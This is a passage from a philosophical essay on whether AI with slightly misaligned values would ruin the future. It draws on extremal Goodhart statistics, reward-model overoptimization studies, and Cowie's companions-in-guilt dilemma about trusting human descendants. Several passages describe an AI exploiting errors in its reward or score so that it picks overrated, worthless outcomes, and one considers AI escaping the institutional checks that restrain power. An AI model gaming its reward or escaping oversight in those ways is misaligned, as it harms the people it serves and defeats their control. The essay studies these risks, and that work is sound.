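The kind of error makes no visible difference with a hundred futures, but with a million, heavy-tailed errors eliminate about nine-tenths of the gain. We would then be much better off with the agent whose values have a correlation of only 0.5 with ours but whose errors are normally distributed. So the loss need not grow with the average disagreement between two sets of values. This is the statistical counterpart of Jenner and Treutlein's point that an AI can be right about nearly every outcome and still choose a worthless one that it overrates.

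The damage also depends on how hard the agent searches. With the same million futures and heavy-tailed errors, an agent that picked at random among the futures scoring at least 3 would get a true value of about 3 on average, compared with 0.5 for the agent that picked the top-scoring future. This supports Carlsmith's suggestion that developers could avoid much of the danger by not building systems that optimize extremely hard.

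Losing the gain from selection leaves us with an ordinary option, which isn't always terrible. In the setting Kwa and colleagues study, it is whatever a language model would have written before further training, which may be quite good. In Carlsmith's argument, it is a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to us. The fragility claim therefore assumes both that errors are heavy-tailed and that most of the futures an agent could choose from are worthless. The second assumption is plausible for a being that can rearrange matter at will, but much less so for a government choosing between tax policies.

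### Errors that are worse than useless

Independence is a strong assumption, because an agent may be most mistaken about the futures that are bad for us. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form, in which the goal is never negative and large errors tend to occur where it is small. As the threshold for the score rises, the expected value of the goal falls towards zero. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the expected value to about a quarter. An agent that optimized the score in such a world would leave us worse off than one that chose at random.

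Light tails are not enough to protect us if errors depend on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value is normally distributed, and the score is exactly right for every option more than one standard deviation from the average. For the middling options, the score has a normal error with a variance of 4. The highest scores therefore nearly always belong to overrated middling options. As the score rises, the expected true value tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better middling options need a smaller error to reach a given score. With either value, further optimization soon stops helping.

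Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written passages looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. Earlier, Leo Gao and colleagues had found that training hard against small reward models eventually makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the two findings are consistent if the errors depend on true quality. So the most favorable case, in which errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, probably doesn't describe even today's systems.

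Which of the three replies works depends more on how the errors are distributed than on their average size. If errors are close to normally distributed for both machines and our descendants, the fragility claim is false and the first reply is right. If they are heavy-tailed for both, small changes of value are dangerous in either case, and a defender of the AI argument is pushed towards the second reply. The third reply would need evidence that errors are heavy-tailed for machines but not for people, or that only machines will search hard enough for the heavy tails to matter.

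### Why surveys of ordinary behaviour can't settle it

The first row of the table shows that an agent choosing from a hundred options at a time makes excellent choices under either kind of error. Someone who saw only those choices would have no warning of what happens when it chooses from a million.

Larger samples help only up to a point. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had put 150,000 randomly chosen queries to a model and found no case in which it badly overrated something terrible. By a standard statistical rule, such cases could still be as common as 3 in 150,000, or 1 in 50,000. An optimizer comparing a million options of the same kind could encounter about twenty of them, and it would choose one if it rated that one highest.

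Even this is too generous, because the options would differ in kind. Questionnaires describe recognisable situations, such as obeying a parent or seeking a promotion. Extreme optimization reaches futures that nobody has thought to describe, and we could not learn how an agent ranks those by asking more questions about parents and promotions. Two people can give the same answers to the whole World Values Survey and still disagree about whether an endlessly repeated moment of bliss would be a good use of a galaxy.

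A better method is to look for the errors deliberately. Kwa and colleagues note that random sampling explores the extreme tail inefficiently, so they also ran a program that searched for text a reward model would score very highly. It found nothing that scored high enough to produce the catastrophic case. But they put the number of possible passages at more than 10^2000, far too many to search in full, and they don't rule out that a stronger search would succeed. The method also requires someone to check whether a high score is deserved. People can do that for a passage of text by reading it, but nobody can inspect a remade galaxy before deciding whether to allow it.

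All of this applies to humans too. Respondents to the World Values Survey have only made choices in a world where others could refuse to go along, and none of them has had a million futures to pick from. So even if further surveys showed that language models' values differ from ours much more than our grandchildren's are likely to, our grandchildren could still be the greater danger if their rare disagreements with us were extreme enough and they had the power to act on them.

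## Whether the case for trusting our descendants also covers AI

Surveys of ordinary behaviour can't show that our grandchildren would use unlimited power well, so people who trust them must have some other reason. That reason either applies to AI systems too or it doesn't. Defenders of moral facts face the same kind of dilemma, and Cowie (2014) argued in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* that their comparison fails either way.

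### Cowie's dilemma

Cowie concedes that reasons for belief exist and that they have all the features error theorists object to in moral facts. But he denies that this supports the existence of moral facts.

His argument is about how we know that the companion facts exist. Let X be any argument for their existence.

1. Either X is good enough to show that the companion facts exist, or it isn't. If it isn't, the comparison has no support, so suppose that it is.
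2. Either X has a counterpart, Y, that shows that moral facts exist, or it has none. If it has none, we have a reason to accept the companion that is not also a reason to accept moral facts, so the two are not on a par. Cowie calls this the objection from *disparity*.
3. If X does have such a counterpart, then Y shows by itself that there are moral facts, and nobody needs the comparison. Cowie calls this the objection from *redundancy*.

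Cuneo argues that denying reasons for belief is self-defeating, but this argument doesn't carry over to moral facts. A person who denies that there are moral facts may have excellent reasons for believing what she says. Cowie concludes that reasons for belief have a special property that moral facts lack. That property may force us to accept reasons for belief, but it doesn't make categorical reasons any less strange, so we can still reject the categorical reasons that lack it.

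Another argument that there are reasons for belief is that without them no belief would be justified, and some beliefs obviously are. This one does have a moral counterpart. Without moral facts, torturing babies for fun wouldn't be wrong, and it obviously is. But anyone who finds the counterpart convincing can reject moral error theory without considering reasons for belief. Cowie allows that the comparison might then give people who already reject the theory a further reason to do so, but it was meant to persuade people who don't.

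Cowie compares the companions theorist with philosophers of mathematics. Many philosophers are reluctant to believe in abstract objects, which have no effects on anything. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should still believe in mathematical objects because our best science can't do without them. They accepted only the mathematical objects that science needs, and not others, such as certain exotic sets, that it probably doesn't. Cowie thinks it would have been cheating to use the first group to justify belief in the second, and that a companions theorist who moves from reasons for belief to moral reasons cheats in the same way.

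Cuneo had expected such a worry. He argued that people who think about the world in imperfect conditions need concepts such as carelessness, dishonesty and closed-mindedness, which are partly about evidence and partly moral. If so, the same argument supports both reasons for belief and moral facts. Cowie doubts most of the argument's steps. He adds that even if it works, it is a direct argument for moral facts, because it doesn't depend on any resemblance between them and reasons for belief.

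A weakness of the dilemma is that it treats support as all or nothing. A person might find the argument about torture fairly persuasive but suspect, with Olson, that evolution would have made us sure of it anyway. Her counterpart is then too weak to settle the matter by itself, and a comparison with something she is surer of could reasonably affect her view.

### The master argument

Critics replied that Cowie had conceded too much, because if there are categorical reasons for belief, error theorists were wrong to deny that categorical reasons exist. In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2016), Cowie admits that his earlier paper developed its worry imperfectly, and he offers what he calls a master argument, which depends on what a reason for belief is.

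Suppose a departure board shows that your train leaves at 8:25. This makes it more probable that it will leave then, and Cowie calls such a connection an *evidential support relation*. Your reason to believe that the train leaves at 8:25 is either just this relation or something more.

If it is something more, an error theorist can agree that the board is evidence and deny that you have any categorical reason to believe it. She already denies that torture is wrong, so she is unlikely to resist denying this too. The companions theorist then can't convince her of the existence premise. *What's Left for the Companions in Guilt Argument?* calls this kind of move the "bullet-biting response" and describes it as crucial to some recent attacks on companions arguments.

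If your reason is just the evidential relation, she can't deny it, because she believes in evidence. But then the reason is no stranger than the many other facts about probability found in science. Moral reasons have no such account, because the most plausible way to explain reasons for action in ordinary terms is by people's desires, and desires can't explain categorical reasons. So the parity premise is false.

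Cowie thinks that a genuine reason to believe something takes more than evidence. Suppose you have evidence about something trivial, such as the number of commas in an old telephone directory, and no purpose of yours depends on it. The evidence bears on what is true, but it is hard to see why you ought to believe anything about the number. He compares evidence to the law in a country with unjust laws. You may have a legal reason to do something terrible, but you would need a further reason to obey the law.

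Cowie also considers two objections to the claim that probability would make reasons for belief unmysterious. The first is that some philosophers explain probability itself by what it is reasonable to believe, which would make those reasons mysterious again. Cowie answers, following Heathwood, that wet streets make it reasonable to think it rained because they make rain more probable, not the other way round. The second, raised by Cosker-Rowland among others, is that it seems arbitrary to say that reasons for belief can be reduced to ordinary facts but moral reasons can't. Cowie sketches three possible explanations for the difference. People can't act intentionally without some desire, but they can form a belief without wanting anything. Belief may aim at truth in a way that has no parallel in action, though he says this explanation needs substantial work. And people may disagree too much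 about morality for anyone to define its terms.

Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, argues that anyone who accepts evidence has already accepted categorical reasons for belief. In his example, a walker finds a paw print that suggests there is a tiger nearby. It would be very odd for the walker to say that he has evidence of a tiger but no reason to believe there is one. Campbell compares this with Moore's example of a person who says that something is true but that he doesn't believe it. But the tiger is a convenient choice, because nearly everybody wants to know about tigers. It sounds much less odd to say that you have evidence about the commas but no reason to form a belief about them.

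In 2014 Cowie claimed that no companions argument could work, whatever the companion. The later master argument covers only comparisons with reasons for belief, and it relies on details about evidence that have nothing to do with AI. So only the 2014 argument could carry over to our descendants unchanged.

### One relation or two

*Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments* (Cosker-Rowland 2016) gives the best-developed answer to the 2014 dilemma. On this view, reasons for belief and moral reasons are cases of the same relation. Dinosaur bones count in favor of a belief about dinosaurs in the same way that a child's danger counts in favor of saving her. If so, someone who accepts reasons for belief has already accepted the relation, and accepting moral reasons too adds more cases of it but nothing new in kind. The only remaining objection is that a theory should contain as few things as possible,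 even things of a kind it already includes. That consideration is weak, and it hardly outweighs the reasons against supposing that all our moral thinking is mistaken.

Cosker-Rowland illustrates this with a story. You come back from an island in the South Pacific where 246 people live and the favourite dish is passion fruit yoghurt. Your very young daughter correctly answers every question you ask about the place. Normally you would assume somebody had told her, but in the story you know there is no explanation. You should then stop expecting her to get the next question about the island wrong, but you should still distrust a stranger who claims to see your future. So one strange case removes the objection to further cases of the same kind, but not to strange things in general.

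Cosker-Rowland argues that the comparison with mathematics also fails. People who accept mathematical objects because science needs them usually hold that we should accept *only* what science needs, so they have a reason to reject any object science can do without. Companions theorists have no such rule, since nobody thinks that a thing exists only if denying it would be self-defeating.

All this depends on the claim that there is just one relation, and part of the evidence for that claim is linguistic. "Reason" is not ambiguous in the way "bank" is, and a single "is a reason" can apply to both a belief and an action in the same sentence. This shows that the word has one meaning, but a word with one meaning can still cover two different things. A jeweller can truthfully say that a ring and a bowl are both jade when one is jadeite and the other is nephrite, a different mineral.

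Das (2017), in *Bad News for Moral Error Theorists*, goes further, arguing that the master argument fails and that there is no good reason to think any argument could succeed in showing that companions arguments as such are inconsistent. He thinks the real dispute is whether reasons for belief are categorical in the same strong sense as moral reasons. Given what error theorists say about moral reasons, he thinks either both are or neither is. Cowie and Rowland describe another answer, from the philosopher Louise Hanson, who thinks the dilemma loses its force once we separate a metaphysical reading of companions arguments from a dialectical one. Wittwer, who has his own objection to companions arguments, judges that Cosker-Rowland and Das made the stronger case in their exchange with Cowie.

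### Four grounds for trusting our descendants

None of these philosophers applies the dilemma to AI, so what follows is an inference from their arguments. In the AI debate, the companion is the human future, and X is whatever makes us think this future won't be almost worthless. If X gives us equal reason to expect a worthwhile future from AI, it answers the target argument directly, and the comparison with our descendants is unnecessary. If X applies only to our descendants, a defender of the target argument can accept it and still fear AI. The no-catastrophe claim has at least four possible grounds, and the dilemma affects each differently.

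Some people's only ground for trusting their descendants is *direct conviction*. They find it incredible that their descendants would turn the universe into something worthless, and they are surer that this won't happen than they are of any argument about optimization. Few people feel as sure about AI, so this ground has no counterpart for AI, and Cowie's objection from disparity seems to apply.

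But conviction alone does little to help the defender, because it doesn't identify what will make our descendants' future good. As with the optimist in the earlier example, it counts against the fragility claim as well as the drift claim. The parity objection therefore has some force here, even though its ground doesn't extend to AI. A defender can avoid the objection by giving up the conviction, as the error theorist gives up her reason to believe in the 8:25.

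Other people rely on the record of past change. Values have been changing for thousands of years, and even an ancient Greek would probably find much to like in the result. Whether this record covers AI depends on how broadly we describe it. If we describe it as agents with new values repeatedly taking over from agents with old ones and keeping a good deal of what the old ones cared about, AI would be one more case. But AI would not be covered if we describe the record more narrowly, as human children taking over from the human parents who raised them, at times when nobody could rearrange the world at will.

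Cosker-Rowland's island example illustrates this problem. The daughter's right answers are evidence about her next answer about the island, but not about a stranger's prophecies. We would need to know whether trusting AI is more like trusting the daughter's next answer or more like trusting the stranger. Robin Hanson often calls AIs our descendants, but that doesn't settle the question.

The narrow description is also a problem for people who trust their descendants. If the record covers only people with limited power, it doesn't cover descendants who can optimize strongly, and X fails at the first step of the dilemma. To include those descendants, we have to describe the record so broadly that a huge increase in power makes no difference. It would then be odd to insist that a change from brains to computers does, because extremal Goodhart applies equally to both. So the record probably covers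 both powerful descendants and AI, or neither. If it covers both, it is a direct argument that changed values do limited harm, and anyone who accepts it can give up the fragility claim without comparing AI with anything.

A third ground is *shared human nature*. Our descendants may go on loving their children and tiring of repetition because human brains work that way. This gives us no reassurance about machines, so it is a clear case of disparity. It is clearer than Cowie's own cases, where his critics could reply that reasons for belief remain categorical however we come to know about them. But relying on human nature means claiming that our descendants' values will not differ from ours in the way that matters, which contradicts the drift claim. The parity objection needs the drift claim to be true, so a critic of the target argument can't use this ground to support the no-catastrophe claim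 and still press the objection.

The master argument has the same structure. If reasons for belief are only facts about probability, we can accept them easily, but only because they lack what made moral reasons strange. Likewise, if we can easily trust our descendants because human nature will keep their values close to ours, that is only because they lack what made AI frightening. An optimist who trusts them for this reason can reject only the drift claim and support the target argument as strongly as before.

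The critic may answer that AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and could pick up human concerns along with human language. This is a serious point, but it directly attacks the target argument's second premise and doesn't depend on any comparison with our descendants. The same is true of Hanson's prediction that AIs will think roughly like humans because they will do human jobs. We can test such claims by studying AI systems.

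The last ground is *institutions that limit power*. Courts, elections and rival states have so far prevented anyone from imposing one set of values on the whole world, and may continue to. This ground also contradicts the drift claim, but by denying the part about strong optimization. It covers AI to the extent that such institutions can restrain AI. A defender who expects one system to become far more powerful than everyone else can agree that institutions will protect us from our descendants and still expect a catastrophe from that system. But if AI systems remain numerous and people can hold them in check, the same institutions count against the target argument's third premise.

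In that case Cowie would presumably call the comparison with our descendants redundant, but that seems wrong here. Almost everything we know about how courts and balances of power work comes from their effects on people, so anyone who thinks they would restrain AI is reasoning from the human case. Similarly, if a company has tested a drug only on adults and wants to know whether it is safe for children, the adult trials are not redundant, because they are the best evidence it has. The redundancy objection assumes that we can know Y without relying on X. That is reasonable when Y is the claim that torturing babies is wrong, but much less reasonable when Y is a forecast of how AI systems will behave under laws that people wrote for one another.

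Many people probably trust their descendants on several grounds at once and have never had to separate them. Two thought experiments can separate them by removing one ground at a time. In the first, a single person a thousand years from now, with a normal human brain and the values of her time, has unlimited power over everything within reach. Anyone who is no longer confident that the future will be good was relying on institutions. In the second, a future population lives under excellent institutions but has redesigned its own brains until little of human psychology is left. Anyone who loses confidence here was relying on human nature. Someone who stays confident in both cases must think that differences in values are fairly harmless in themselves, and has no obvious reason to accept the fragility claim about AI.

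### A strict rule and a rule with exceptions

Cowie's critics were right that a single categorical reason refutes the premise that there are none, even if we learned of it in a special way. Cowie's reply works only against a weaker premise, that we should reject categorical reasons unless something forces us to accept them.

The fragility claim also has two versions. On the *strict* version, agents with different values who optimize strongly ruin the future every time. On the *default* version, they ruin it unless something prevents them. A single good future made by such agents would refute the strict version, whatever our reason for expecting that future. Similarly, if a farmer says that the ice on his pond will give way under anyone who steps on it, one child who walks across proves him wrong, whether we saw her do it or heard about it from a reliable neighbour.

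A counterexample to the fragility claim does have to meet the claim's conditions, though. Descendants don't meet them if their nature keeps their values close to ours or their institutions keep them from optimizing strongly. Human nature and institutions can therefore support the no-catastrophe claim without providing a counterexample even to the strict version of the fragility claim. To offer a counterexample, someone has to accept the drift claim and still expect a good future, based on either conviction or the record, broadly described.

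Jenner and Treutlein's calculation about small errors already counts against the strict version, even without the comparison to our descendants. So a careful defender will prefer the default version, which can still hold if there is an exception.

Suppose the farmer says instead that the ice usually gives way unless something prevents it. When the child gets across, the farmer can keep his rule if he can explain why she didn't fall in. If she got across because she weighs twenty kilos, that gives an adult no reason to feel safe. If her father had laid planks on the ice, the next person may be safe too, provided the planks are still there and will bear the weight. If the farmer can't explain it at all, we should begin to doubt that the ice is as thin as he thinks.

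A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an unexplained exception can matter. Suppose a defender gives a probability of 0.8 to the view that strong optimizers with different values ruin the future in 95 percent of cases, and 0.2 to the view that they do so in only half. The probability that the next such case ends in ruin is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86. Now he learns of one exception that he can't explain. Exceptions are ten times as common on the second view, so his probability for the first falls to about 0.29, and his probability that the next case ends in ruin falls to about 0.63. If he can explain the exception by something that the next case lacks, he has no reason to move from 0.86.

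The calculation assumes that both cases fall under the same rule, as Cosker-Rowland assumes about the two kinds of reason. It also treats the exception as known. Nobody knows that our descendants will make a good future, so hearing the parity objection should have a smaller effect than calculated.

A defender who gives up the strict version also needs a reason to accept the default one. Cosker-Rowland considers a similar fallback in metaethics, the rule that we should presume something doesn't exist if it would be a categorical reason. Cosker-Rowland says that error theorists have given no argument for this rule, and that it may appeal to people only because they confuse it with one that already assumes there are no categorical reasons. The default fragility claim has somewhat more support, because Extremal Goodhart provides an argument for it that doesn't assume every such future is bad.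 That argument works only if agents sometimes make very large errors about what we value.

So a defender who accepts the default version and also trusts our descendants has to say what will protect their future, and then show that AI won't have the same protection. It hardly matters here whether the protection keeps our descendants from meeting the conditions of the fragility claim or makes meeting them harmless. The defender can't identify the protection from conviction alone, and can identify it from the historical record only if we know why past changes did so little damage. If the protection is human nature, he has to show that training on human writing gives AI systems nothing similar. If it is divided power, he has to show that AI will escape the checks that hold our descendants, which depends partly on what people do about those checks in the meantime.
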